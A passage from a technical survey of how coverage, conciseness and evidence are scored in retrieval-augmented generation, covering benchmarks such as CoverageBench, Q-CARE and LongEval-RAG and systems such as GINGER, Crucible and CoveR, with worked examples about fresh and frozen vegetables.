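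When an answer leaves out a facet, a developer needs to know whether any document in the collection covered it. CoverageBench, which Samuel and colleagues assembled from seven existing datasets, links each nugget to the documents that contain it. Evaluators can then use the same nuggets to score both the documents a system retrieves and the answer it writes. The benchmark has 334 topics, and its published baselines are for retrieval only.

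Here subtopic recall is the share of a topic's nuggets that appear somewhere in the first 20 documents. The last column gives the best result among six retrieval setups.

| Dataset | Source of the nuggets | Topics | Nuggets per topic | Best subtopic recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuCLIR 2024 | Assessors' questions and answers | 19 | 14.9 | 0.839 |
| RAGTIME 2025 | Assessors' questions and answers | 34 | 15.6 | 0.773 |
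| TREC RAG 2024 | Nuggets from the track | 56 | 13.9 | 0.935 |
| CRUX-MultiNews | Sub-questions from human summaries | 100 | 14.2 | 0.831 |
| CRUX-DUC04 | Sub-questions from human summaries | 50 | 7.8 | 0.839 |
| CAsT 2020 | Successive questions in a conversation | 25 | 6.1 | 0.639 |
| Fair Ranking 2022 | Attributes such as region and popularity | 50 | 29.7 | 0.217 |

Keyword search averaged a subtopic recall of 0.565 across the seven datasets, and Qwen3-8B, a model that matches by meaning, averaged 0.683. Reordering the results with another model, Rank1-7B, raised these averages to 0.639 and 0.702.

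Results with higher relevance scores were not always more complete. On NeuCLIR, reordering Qwen3-8B's results raised nDCG slightly, from 0.819 to 0.821, but lowered subtopic recall from 0.836 to 0.786. Alpha-nDCG, which reduces the credit for repeated nuggets, also fell, from 0.627 to 0.613. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the reordering favoured documents on particular aspects of the topic and pushed others out of the top 20.

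The average over all seven datasets is hard to interpret because a "nugget" means something different in each, so results for single datasets are more informative. For Fair Ranking, Samuel and colleagues turned keyword lists into requests for a broad overview. The architecture request asks for styles from different regions and periods, by both famous and lesser-known architects. Its nuggets include "South America" and "Medium-Low" popularity, so a document can cover a nugget without containing any particular fact. Excluding Fair Ranking raises the best setup's average from 0.70 to 0.80.

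Many of the links between nuggets and documents also come from a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. For RAGTIME, the model made 686,576 judgments and found a nugget in 38,108 cases. It recovered 72% of the links implied by the assessors' work on the reports. Samuel and colleagues inspected 60 of the links it had missed and found that 17 were correct. If that sample is typical and the recovered links are correct, the model found about 90% of the correct links.

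On the 2024 RAG topics, the model found nuggets in more documents than the assessors had labelled relevant. It found at least one nugget in 90% of the documents with that label, but only 69% of the documents in which it found a nugget were labelled relevant. If it was wrong about some of the other 31%, the benchmark will overstate how much a system retrieved and count facts the writing model never received as facts it left out.

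Linking nuggets to documents can show which facets the collection contains, but it can't add a facet missing from the list. If no document covers a facet, a developer can remove it to compare search methods more fairly, or keep it to show what readers still won't find. It would be sensible to report figures with and without these facets, especially if the developer can add documents.

### Asking people before the model

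A model's draft can influence the person who edits it, as may have happened at TREC in 2024. Dietz calls this rubber-stamping in a June 2026 proposal, *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Under this proposal, people choose the nuggets and a language model searches the answers for them. An expert reads answers from several systems in random order, without seeing the systems' names, and highlights important passages or writes notes. The expert puts each nugget into one of three categories:

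- "Must have" is for critical information, without which an answer is unacceptable.
- "Should have" is for information that is important or useful but not essential.
- "Avoid" is for statements that are wrong, off-topic or otherwise undesirable.

In the paper's example, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". The language model turns this into a question about how rising global demand for avocados has contributed to crime and problems for law enforcement. The expert can edit the wording and then check which answers match it. A nugget that is too specific will match no answers, and one that is too general will match every good answer, so it can't help rank them.

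The "avoid" category lets a list penalize harmful content as well as omissions. An ordinary coverage score treats a dangerous claim about food storage like any other text that matches no facet. An "avoid" nugget for that claim can lower the final score. The expert can adjust the category weights, so the same answers can get different totals.

The paper describes a prototype and reports no experiment, so it is not yet known whether experts produce better lists with it. Reading system answers first may also anchor the experts, making them less likely to think of a fact that every system omitted. An expert could reduce this risk by writing down a few essential facets before reading any answers.

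At the end of the process, the expert checks whether the ranking agrees with their own impression of the systems. Dietz intends this as quality control, and it could well expose a badly worded nugget. But an expert who keeps adjusting nuggets and weights until the expected system wins learns nothing from the score. Testing the finished list on new answers would help guard against this.

### How splitting and merging facets changes the score

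Even a list with the right content can give a misleading score if it divides that content badly. In one Long2RAG example, a single key point is that independent artists need to understand five music licensing terms. An answer explained two of them, the synchronization licence and the master use licence, but got no credit because the point was incomplete. If each term had been a separate key point, the answer would have earned at least two. But the list would then have had five items on terminology, and the average question in the benchmark has only about seven key points.

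The four invented answers about fresh and frozen vegetables show how far this can go. Suppose one evaluator merges the original six facets into two broad themes. "Health" covers nutrient losses in freezing and storage, the effect of cooking and added salt, while "practical matters" covers how freezing is done, cost and taste. Another evaluator keeps five of the original facets but splits the sixth, nutrient losses in freezing, into eight, one for each nutrient. Assume that Answer D discusses all eight nutrients, A discusses five, and B and C discuss two each.

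| Answer | Two themes | Original six facets | Thirteen facets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, freezing losses only | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| B, broader | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| C, B plus cost and taste | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| D, freezing losses in detail | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

None of the answers has changed. With two themes, B and C both get full marks even though neither mentions salt, and C gets no credit for discussing cost and taste. With thirteen facets, D ranks first even though it covers only one of the original six, because eight of the thirteen are about freezing losses.

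The effect is easy to calculate. If an answer covers c of n facets and the evaluator splits one facet into k, then

new score if the answer covers all k parts = (c + k - 1) / (n + k - 1)

new score if the answer covers none of them = c / (n + k - 1), provided it did not cover the original facet

For D, c is 1, n is 6 and k is 8, which gives 8/13. Splitting a facet therefore raises the scores of answers that cover it thoroughly and lowers the scores of answers that ignore it, just as giving it a larger weight would. A facet can be split by accident if a model finds many facts on one theme in its documents, or if several experts add nearly identical items.

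Giving each theme a fixed weight can prevent this. If each of the original six facets is worth one sixth of the score, and the eight nutrients share the sixth for freezing losses, D scores 0.17 again. B gets (2/8 + 3)/6, or 0.54, and C gets 0.71. The evaluator can still see from the detailed items which nutrients are missing, but those items no longer determine the ranking. The evaluator has to choose the themes, though, and others may dispute that choice too.

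### Disagreement over what matters

Weighting all claims equally is also a choice. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, criticize factuality scores that treat vital claims and minor details alike. Such scores tend to change little when key information is missing or wrong. *Beyond Precision* addresses a similar problem with importance-weighted recall.

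Importance depends on the reader, however. Someone with high blood pressure may care more about added salt than about vitamins. If salt counts three times as much as each of the other five facets, the total weight is 8, and an answer that discusses only salt and freezing losses scores 4/8, the same as Answer B. Equal scores may be right for that reader, but most people would probably find B more useful.

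No source of facets avoids the problem. A language model gives one ranking of importance and doesn't show how many people would disagree with it. A summary reflects its writer's priorities, and a rubric reflects those of the experts who wrote it. When several people are available, an evaluator can weight facets by their votes, as Lin and Demner-Fushman did. When the groups of readers are known in advance, it seems better to keep a separate list of facets for each group and report a score for each, because an average may suit none of them.

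### Mentioning a view and agreeing with it

Disputed questions add a difficulty because a facet may be a position rather than a fact. Samarinas and colleagues think an ideal answer about a piece of legislation should cover the views of all political parties. An answer can report these views without agreeing with any of them, but an automatic judge may not distinguish reporting from agreeing if the facet is badly worded.

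Suppose a facet reads "The tax will reduce investment". An answer might report that the opposition expects the tax to reduce investment and then explain why most studies disagree. Long2RAG checks whether an answer entails each key point, so a strict judge would mark this facet as missing, while an answer that simply asserted the claim would pass. Rewording the facet as "The opposition expects the tax to reduce investment" would give the first answer credit for reporting the view. It would also make the facet a factual claim that a search can check, which matters for methods such as ICAT that count only supported claims.

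"Avoid" nuggets need the same care. If the nugget is "Frozen vegetables contain no vitamins", a careless judge might penalize an answer that mentions this belief to correct it. The nugget should specify that the answer presents the belief as true.

The list also has to include the right positions. Dejl, Barry and colleagues, in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, count underrepresented viewpoints as omissions, alongside missing information. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* starts from a sample of human responses, rather than a list of opinions written in advance, and measures which parts of their range the models' responses cover. This could reveal a common view that experts had overlooked, but the result depends on who is in the sample.

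The popularity of a view is also a poor guide to how well the evidence supports it. Plain coverage gives the same credit for describing a weak position as for describing a well-supported one, so an answer that presents them as equally credible can get full marks. An evaluator who considers that misleading could add a facet on the strength of the evidence for each position, but would then have to judge part of the dispute.

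## 2026: scoring coverage, concision and evidence together

A system can raise its coverage by writing more, and it can get credit for a facet by making a false statement about it. Q-CARE, a framework that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, tries to expose both problems by scoring each answer separately for coverage, concision and evidence. It needs no reference answer and works on both factoid and open-ended questions.

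### Three scores for one answer

A language model carries out every step. By default this is Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It splits the question into sub-questions (which the paper calls sub-queries) and the answer into claims, then makes three comparisons:

1. which retrieved passages contain enough information to answer each sub-question
2. which claims help to answer each sub-question
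3. which claims each passage supports

Finally, the model judges whether the claims it has matched to a sub-question are together enough to answer it. If they are, the sub-question counts as covered.

completeness = covered sub-questions / all sub-questions

conciseness = claims that help to answer a covered sub-question / all claims in the answer

verifiableness = claims that at least one retrieved passage supports / all claims in the answer

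Completeness is a form of coverage, and verifiableness is the same as faithfulness. The table applies the formulas to the invented answers about fresh and frozen vegetables, using the four core facets as sub-questions.

| Answer | Completeness | Conciseness | Verifiableness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, freezing losses only | 1/4 = 0.25 | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| B, broader | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
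| C, B plus cost and taste | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| D, freezing losses in detail | 1/4 = 0.25 | 8/8 = 1.0 | 8/8 = 1.0 |

The first column shows the problem with A, which ranked first on faithfulness alone. B loses points on conciseness for explaining how freezing is done, and C loses more for discussing cost and taste. A reader on a budget would not call that padding, but the conciseness metric counts anything outside the list of sub-questions as irrelevant.

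The final check can change both completeness and conciseness. Suppose B makes two claims about cooking, and the judge decides that they don't fully answer the sub-question. Completeness falls to 2/4, and conciseness falls from 6/8 to 4/8 because claims about a partly answered sub-question don't count as useful.

The three scores also don't show whether B's unsupported claim contributed to its completeness score. Q-CARE stores the matches, so an evaluator could check this, or recompute completeness from supported claims only, as ICAT does.

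Q-CARE would probably not produce these four sub-questions. Its prompt instructs the model to add no background knowledge and not to split a question that has a single focus. The question "Are fresh or frozen vegetables healthier?" mentions neither cooking nor salt. The benchmark's open-ended questions have only 2.04 sub-questions on average, compared with about 20 in the method of Xie and colleagues. Completeness therefore mostly measures whether an answer addresses everything the question explicitly asks. The score would reflect a missing facet such as salt only if the judge considered the question unanswered without it.

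### Scoring the retrieved passages

Ordinary retrieval precision counts each passage as relevant or not. Q-CARE gives partial credit instead. For the passage at rank i, let

r(i) = sub-questions that the passage can answer alone / all sub-questions

C-Prec@k = (r(1) + ... + r(k)) / k

C-DCG@k = sum for i from 1 to k of r(i) / log₂(i + 1)

C-nDCG@k = C-DCG@k / C-DCG@k of the same passages in their best order

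Neither score penalizes repetition. Suppose a question has four sub-questions, and one retriever returns ten passages that all answer the same one. Each passage has an r of 0.25, so C-Prec@10 is 0.25. A second retriever returns four passages that each answer a different sub-question, followed by six useless ones. Its C-Prec@10 is only 0.10, although the writing model has material for the whole answer. C-nDCG@10 is 1 for both. Subtopic recall, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2003, would be 1/4 for the first retriever and 4/4 for the second. Evaluators still need a measure of that kind to check whether the passages together cover the question.

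### How Choi and colleagues tested it

The benchmark has 320 questions, 40 from each of eight datasets. Half are closed questions with a definite answer. The open-ended half comes from ELI5, a set of biomedical questions, and two sets of science and technology questions from Stack Exchange forums. For each question, a keyword search retrieved ten passages and eight language models each wrote an answer, for a total of 2,560 answers.

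GPT-5 split the questions into sub-questions and the answers into claims, and crowdworkers checked the results. Three workers then labelled each possible match between sub-questions, claims and passages, and the majority decided. The human scores were calculated from these labels using Q-CARE's own formulas. The table shows how well each automatic method correlated with the human scores when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

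| Method | Completeness, closed questions | Completeness, open-ended questions | Verifiableness, open-ended questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGEval | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| RAGChecker | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Core sub-question coverage | 0.28 | 0.23 | Not applicable |
| RAGAS | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Q-CARE | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Q-CARE leads in every column, and its lead in completeness is large on open-ended questions. But its completeness scores have a correlation of 0.47 with human scores, which accounts for only about 22% of their variation, so the score for a single answer is a rough estimate. (An appendix gives 0.50 for what appears to be the same setup.) The correlation for conciseness was lower, at 0.36.

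The comparison put some of the competing methods at a disadvantage. RAGAS has no completeness score that works without a reference answer, so Choi and colleagues used its answer relevance score instead. RAGChecker's recall depends on the datasets' reference answers.

The comparison with string metrics uses the average of human scores for completeness, conciseness and verifiableness. On open-ended questions, this human average had a correlation of 0.014 with a containment check, 0.209 with ROUGE-L and 0.407 with Q-CARE's own average. On closed questions, the correlations were 0.369, 0.357 and 0.547, respectively.

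Scoring passages by coverage also changed which retrievers looked best. Choi and colleagues ranked 21 retrieval setups by ordinary precision and by C-Prec@10, using 400 open-ended and 400 closed questions. Between the two metrics, 17 setups changed rank on open-ended questions and 14 on closed ones. The rank correlation between the two question types was 0.89 under C-Prec@10, compared with 0.55 under ordinary precision. Choi and colleagues count this consistency in the method's favour, but it is weak evidence because a judge with the same bias on both types of question would also produce similar rankings.

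Precision and nDCG tracked the quality of the finished answers more closely when weighted by coverage. On open-ended questions, correlation with the average human score rose from 0.264 to 0.391 for precision and from 0.331 to 0.431 for nDCG.

### How much the test favours Q-CARE

The human labels follow Q-CARE's own division of the question. Crowdworkers judged matches between units that GPT-5 had produced, not how complete an answer was overall, so a method that defines completeness differently would score badly even if readers preferred it. The workers did approve the splitting, with all three agreeing in at least 97% of cases, but checking that the listed sub-questions are valid is much easier than noticing that an important one is missing.

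This also weakens the evidence from an experiment in which Choi and colleagues removed the splitting step. On ELI5, the result for completeness fell from 0.487 to 0.391 with the default judge and from 0.816 to 0.343 with a larger Qwen model. These figures are presumably correlations with the human labels. Since those labels were made for split questions, a method that leaves questions whole would be unlikely to match them.

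A more independent test uses MTRAG, a set of multi-turn conversations with human ratings of faithfulness and completeness. Choi and colleagues report that Q-CARE did best on three of MTRAG's four datasets for each rating. The completeness result depends on taking the better of two judge models for each dataset. With the default judge, Q-CARE beat all six older metrics on two datasets, and with the larger Qwen model it did so on a different pair. Q-CARE is competitive on this test, but its lead is much less clear than on its own benchmark.

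The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of method. These are Q-CARE's correlations on open-ended questions with four judges:

| Judge model | Completeness | Verifiableness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.47 | 0.69 |

A very small model clearly isn't good enough as a judge, but above that size, more capable models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-30B and did worse on completeness. With GPT-5-mini, Q-CARE only equalled the 0.23 that core sub-question coverage reached with Qwen. Choi and colleagues did not rerun the competing methods with the other judges, so Q-CARE's lead might be smaller with some of them.

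The three larger judges gave similar results for verifiableness, probably because that task gives the judge a passage to check against. For completeness, the judge has to decide alone what a sufficient answer would be. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, six low-cost model configurations graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the choice of configuration explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. On the twelve questions with the more detailed rubrics, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and scores rose. These figures measure whether judges agree with each other rather than with people, but they suggest that adding an expected answer to each sub-question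 would help more than using a better judge.

Like faithfulness, verifiableness does not test whether a claim is true, even with a perfect judge. When passages on a disputed question disagree, two contradictory claims can both pass.

### Why 0.23 and 82% are compatible

In 2024, Xie and colleagues' method picked the answer people preferred 82% of the time. A correlation of 0.23 looks like a failure to replicate that result. The use of different statistics explains little of the gap between the two results. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.23 would mean picking the more complete of two answers about 57% of the time.

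The targets differ more. The 82% is for overall preference and uses a weighted mix of all three types of sub-question. Choi and colleagues tested core coverage, which had reached 78%, and compared it with completeness over about two sub-questions per question. An answer that addresses both sub-questions gets full marks under the human labels but may address only four of a dozen core sub-questions on a GPT-4 list, so both scores can be accurate by their own definitions.

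The answers were also shorter than those in the study by Xie and colleagues, who had chosen questions with long answers. Choi and colleagues told the models to answer "only the query directly", and the open-ended answers average 4.69 claims. An answer with so few claims can hardly address a dozen sub-questions, so core coverage would be low for nearly every answer and would distinguish poorly between them.

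Finally, GPT-4 was the judge in 2024 and Qwen3-30B in 2026. Q-CARE's own result fell from 0.47 to 0.23 when the judge changed, so the different judges could explain much of the gap. The 2026 result shows that core coverage transfers poorly to short answers with another judge. It doesn't overturn the finding about preferences, which nobody has yet repeated on the original pairs with a newer judge.

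### Longer answers usually cover more

Choi and colleagues added conciseness because a longer answer has more chances to address a sub-question. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that coverage rises with length, but their conclusions differ on how much of a fault this is.

The most direct experiment is in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), where two models answered 406 clinical scenarios with instructions to be concise, normal or detailed. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' rubric scores rose with length. However, a model told to be detailed also includes more medical content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The paper estimates a correction from these two models and applies it to all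 ten it tests, which assumes the others would respond to the instructions in the same way.

Longer reports deserve some of the extra credit they get. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which scores long research reports against expert criteria, found that longer reports met more criteria and attributed this partly to real information. Reports from Gemini's research tool averaged around 7,500 words and those from Perplexity's about 1,800, so the Gemini reports very likely covered more.

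The correlation between length and coverage also depends on the list used for scoring. At TREC 2026, Zendel and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.42 in the first batch, which used human-written rubrics, and 0.72 in the second, which used automatic nuggets. The topics differed too, but automatic lists plausibly contain more minor details, which longer answers cover.

Longer answers don't necessarily cover more. The TREC answers by Irankhah and colleagues averaged nearly 1,000 words but covered 54% of the vital rubric items in the first batch, well below the median run's 72%. One of Zendel and colleagues' runs averaged 613 words and covered 83.1%, while another averaged 830 words and covered 82.4%.

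Lin's exam experiment shows how easy it is to misread such correlations. Among answers to the same question, longer ones got higher marks, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. But models that generally wrote more did not score higher, so Lin concludes that the judges had no preference for length as such. Models may simply write more on the questions they can answer well. This may not carry over to a list of 20 loosely related facets, because exam questions have fixed marks and most have an official answer.

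The type of rubric item also matters. Across 4,000 answers from successive versions of one model, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a strong correlation with answer length for items that require something to be present and essentially none for items that require something to be absent. A list that only rewards the presence of facts therefore needs a separate check on excess or error, such as a word limit, a conciseness score or Dietz's "avoid" nuggets.

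Counting claims detects a different kind of excess than counting words does. Answer D's eight claims about freezing losses are all relevant, so its conciseness score is perfect, even if one or two claims would have been enough. The length allowance that Voorhees introduced in 2003 would penalize a wordy answer with few nuggets, but it would allow claims about cost and taste if they were on the nugget list. Neither method measures whether an answer is pleasant to read.

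### LongEval-RAG and its 33 measures

One way to handle these trade-offs is to publish many scores and let readers choose. LongEval-RAG, a task at the 2026 edition of the European evaluation campaign CLEF, did this. Its 47 questions each came with ten scientific documents, some of them irrelevant, and systems had to write cited answers from those documents alone. According to Yang and Wu (2026), in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*, the organisers supplied 33 measures and recommended a compact subset. Yang and Wu report six:

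- ROUGE-L and BERTScore, for similarity to a reference answer
- precision, the share of cited documents that are relevant
- nugget coverage
- average grade, for how well the answer addresses the nuggets
- TFC1, which favours answers that repeat the question's words

Of the team's runs, rule-minilm scored highest on four of the six metrics, with a nugget coverage of 0.367 and a precision of 0.975. Two other runs led on ROUGE-L and TFC1. An LLM judge that the team used during development preferred a fourth run, whose coverage was 0.336.

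Two of the team's runs had effectively the same settings, so the difference between their scores gives an estimate of the noise. Their ROUGE-L scores differed by 0.008, which is 40% of the range across the team's runs. Their nugget coverage differed by 0.004, about 5% of its range. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a lead on ROUGE-L meant little here.

With 33 measures, almost any system can lead on at least one. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports five runs, of which the organisers' naive baseline had the lowest nugget coverage, at 0.124. But the baseline scored 0.859 on an automatic measure classed under "coverage", on which the other four runs scored between -0.404 and 0.165. Teams should therefore choose their main measures before they see the results.

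Michaels and Johnson used RAGAS, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, to check whether the documents support an answer's claims. None of the six measures tests this, since an answer can cite a relevant document that doesn't contain the claim. They compared two strong models, which read the documents directly, with two pipelines built on the smaller Gemma 4 31B. One of these pipelines filtered out weak passages before writing and removed unsupported citations afterwards.

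| Run | Precision of cited documents | Nugget coverage | Faithfulness to the ten documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.000 | 0.443 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.904 | 0.308 | 0.559 |
| Gemma 4, standard pipeline | 0.766 | 0.210 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 4, with filtering | 0.692 | 0.152 | 0.784 |

Ranking the systems by coverage gives the exact reverse of ranking them by faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 cited only relevant documents and covered the most nuggets, but the judge found no support for about 45% of its claims. Michaels and Johnson think the two strong models relied on what they had learned in training, so those claims may still be true. The filtered pipeline declined to answer when it lacked evidence, which improves faithfulness but reduces coverage.

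The figures are imprecise. Michaels and Johnson did not have people check the judge, and the filtering did not significantly improve citation faithfulness over the standard pipeline. The gap of about 0.2 between the strong models and the pipelines is more convincing.

### One score or several

Merging the scores gives a single ranking, which is convenient for a shared task or choosing a product. RAGTIME 2025, the TREC track on cited reports, ranks systems by the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and sentence support, the share of cited sentences whose citations support them. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a stricter main score that gives credit for coverage only when the evidence supports every sentence. Choi and colleagues take a plain average of their three scores when they need one number.

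Applied to the vegetable answers, with Q-CARE's completeness as coverage and its verifiableness as support, these rules disagree completely:

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of completeness, conciseness and verifiableness | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Harmonic mean of completeness and verifiableness | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Completeness, or zero if any claim lacks support | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

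B wins under the first rule, C under the second and A under the third. The plain average lets A's perfect conciseness and verifiableness make up for covering only a quarter of the sub-questions. The harmonic mean prevents this but doesn't account for padding. The strict rule might suit advice on drug doses, where one invented claim can do serious harm. For a general question about vegetables, it seems excessive to prefer the answer that discusses only freezing.

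Another option is to combine coverage and evidence for each fact. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes how Auto-ARGUE counts a nugget as covered only if the report cites a document that contains it. This prevents a system from getting credit for unsupported text, and it needs no weights to combine the two measures. But a low score can mean either that facts are missing or that their citations are, and a developer would fix these problems differently. Publishing coverage with and without the citation requirement would distinguish them.

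Merged scores are also harder for a simple judge to reproduce. Farzi and colleagues tried to predict the RAGTIME rankings with a judge that graded only relevance. Kendall's tau was 0.67 to 0.69 with the ranking by nugget coverage, but 0.47 to 0.54 with the ranking by merged score. Adding a citation check raised tau with the merged ranking from 0.47 to 0.58 for one judge model and left it about the same for the other. The official RAGTIME scores also came from a language model, so these correlations measure agreement between automatic judges.

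For diagnosing a system, separate scores are clearly better. These are Q-CARE's results for four models from 2025 on 400 open-ended questions:

| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Verifiableness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

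The averages for GPT-oss-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only 0.04, but the systems have different weaknesses. About a third of the claims from GPT-oss-20B had no support in the passages, compared with 13% for Gemini, while Gemini left a third of the sub-questions unanswered. A hospital and a travel site could reasonably choose differently between them. If either needs a single ranking, it could set a minimum for verifiableness and then rank the remaining systems by completeness, which at least makes the priority explicit.

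## 2026: what happens when systems are optimised for coverage

Developers can use coverage to design a RAG system as well as to score it. Xie and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2024 by searching separately for each core sub-question. By 2026, researchers had built a retriever trained on sub-questions, a method that picks documents by how many sub-questions they jointly answer, and systems that write answers from their own lists of nuggets. Each raised at least one coverage score. It is harder to tell how much the answers improved, because a language model did most of the scoring, sometimes with methods much like those inside the systems being scored.

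### Writing an answer from nuggets

Łajewska and Balog (2025), in *GINGER*, describe a system that writes its answer in five steps:

1. GPT-4 marks the nuggets in each retrieved passage without changing the text.
2. A clustering program groups nuggets on the same facet, so that repeated facts end up together.
3. A ranking model orders the groups by relevance to the question.
4. GPT-4 summarises each of the top groups in one sentence of about 35 words.
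5. An optional last step rewrites the sentences so that they read smoothly.

GINGER was entered in the 2024 RAG track at TREC. These are the track's fully automatic strict vital scores for versions without the rewriting step and for a baseline in which GPT-4 answers directly from the passages.

| System | Passages | Length limit | Strict vital score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 baseline | 5 | About 100 words | 0.247 |
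| GINGER | 5 | 3 sentences | 0.213 |
| GINGER | 10 | 400 words | 0.369 |
| GINGER | 20 | 400 words | 0.427 |

GINGER's best version scored 73% higher than the baseline, but it used four times as many passages and its responses could be about four times as long. With five passages and three sentences, GINGER scored slightly lower than the baseline. Other teams' runs under the track's 400-word limit are a fairer comparison. The two that Łajewska and Balog list scored 0.357 and 0.261.

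Łajewska and Balog credit the gain mainly to nuggets, because replacing the clustering or ranking method changed the score little. But every version in that test used nuggets, so the test can't show how much nuggets contribute.

*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Crucible, a system that copies the evaluator's approach more closely. A language model reads the retrieved documents and writes nuggets as question-and-answer pairs, the same format TREC assessors use for cited reports. After merging paraphrases, the system keeps the 20 best pairs and looks for passages that answer each question. It condenses each passage into a sentence with one citation, then builds the report from the best sentence for each nugget.

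The test used 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR pilot. Assessors had written the evaluation nuggets, and Auto-ARGUE, the automatic judge for reports with citations, checked which nuggets each report contained.

| System | Nugget recall | Citations that support their sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crucible | 0.584 | 0.595 |
| Crucible with an extra check | 0.562 | 0.932 |
| BulletPoints, a top system from the 2024 pilot | 0.508 | 0.835 |
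| GINGER with GPT-4o | 0.230 | 0.450 |
| GPT Researcher, a general research tool | 0.177 | 0.571 |

Crucible's recall is more than twice GINGER's, but GINGER was built for a different task and did not originally produce citations. Crucible's lead over BulletPoints, which was built for this task, is much smaller. Crucible and the judge also ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the extra check reuses Auto-ARGUE's prompts. Dietz and colleagues say it is quite possible that this overlap explains the near-perfect citation score.

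Crucible later ran without the extra check in Rag4Reports, a shared task based on the RAGTIME 2025 data. Dietz and Yang report in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* that Crucible's three runs covered 42.5% to 47.0% of the assessors' nuggets, while another team's three runs covered 44% to 45%. Crucible's advantage in coverage was therefore small in this task. One run from a third team covered 46.9%, but citations supported only 3.6% of its sentences.

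### Retrieving documents that cover more

GINGER and Crucible mostly change what happens after the search, while *Search for Coverage* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a retriever, CoveR, that changes the search itself. Like many retrievers, CoveR returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The usual training data mark only one or a few relevant documents per question, which can teach a retriever to return ten documents that all make the same point.

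CoveR's training data come from *Researchy Questions*, which already has GPT-4's sub-questions for each query. Llama 3.3 70B graded how well candidate documents answered each sub-question, from 0 to 5, for a total of 24 million grades. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as an answer, so that

coverage of a document = sub-questions it answers / all sub-questions

Training then moves the question's vector towards documents that answer between half and three quarters of the sub-questions, and away from documents that answer none. It does this by minimising

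loss = -log [exp(s(q, d⁺) / t) / sum over d of exp(s(q, d) / t)]

Here s is the cosine similarity, q the question, d⁺ a document with high coverage, and t a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The sum runs over d⁺ and the low-coverage documents. The loss is close to zero when the question is much more similar to d⁺ than to any low-coverage document. A second, smaller term pulls the question's similarity scores towards the average scores of its sub-questions.

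On the NeuCLIR requests, the first ten documents from CoveR contained 67% of the nuggets on average, compared with 55% for the same model trained only on ordinary relevance data. The share rose from 58% to 63% on DUC-2004 and from 52% to 59% on Multi-News, two sets based on news summaries. Performance on 13 ordinary search tasks hardly changed.

However, CoveR was trained on the relevance data plus the new questions, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the coverage labels. SPLADE-v3, an existing retriever without coverage training, reached 74% on NeuCLIR, although CoveR did better on the other two sets. The nugget labels for NeuCLIR came from people, while those for the other two sets came from a language model. Ju and colleagues evaluated only the retrieved documents, so the results do not show whether CoveR leads to fuller answers.

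CoveR also scores each document separately, so it has no direct way to avoid choosing two documents that answer the same sub-questions. *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, from October 2026, adds a step to reduce this overlap. GPT-4o writes ten sub-questions, and a smaller model estimates which of them each of 100 candidate documents answers. The system then repeatedly picks the document that answers the most remaining sub-questions, until it has ten documents. Suppose one document on frozen vegetables answers sub-questions 1, 2 and 3, another answers 1 and 2, and a third answers only 4. The system picks the first and then the third, even though the second answers more sub-questions overall.

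On 56 queries from the 2024 RAG track, a retriever trained on relevance had an alpha-nDCG of 0.625 over the first ten documents. Coverage training raised this to 0.656, and the selection step raised it further to 0.702. But the selection step only increased the share of nuggets found anywhere in the ten documents from 76.2% to 77.0%, so its benefit came mostly from placing new nuggets earlier in the list. That helps a person who reads from the top, but matters less for a language model that receives all ten documents at once.

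### Fuller evidence without fuller answers

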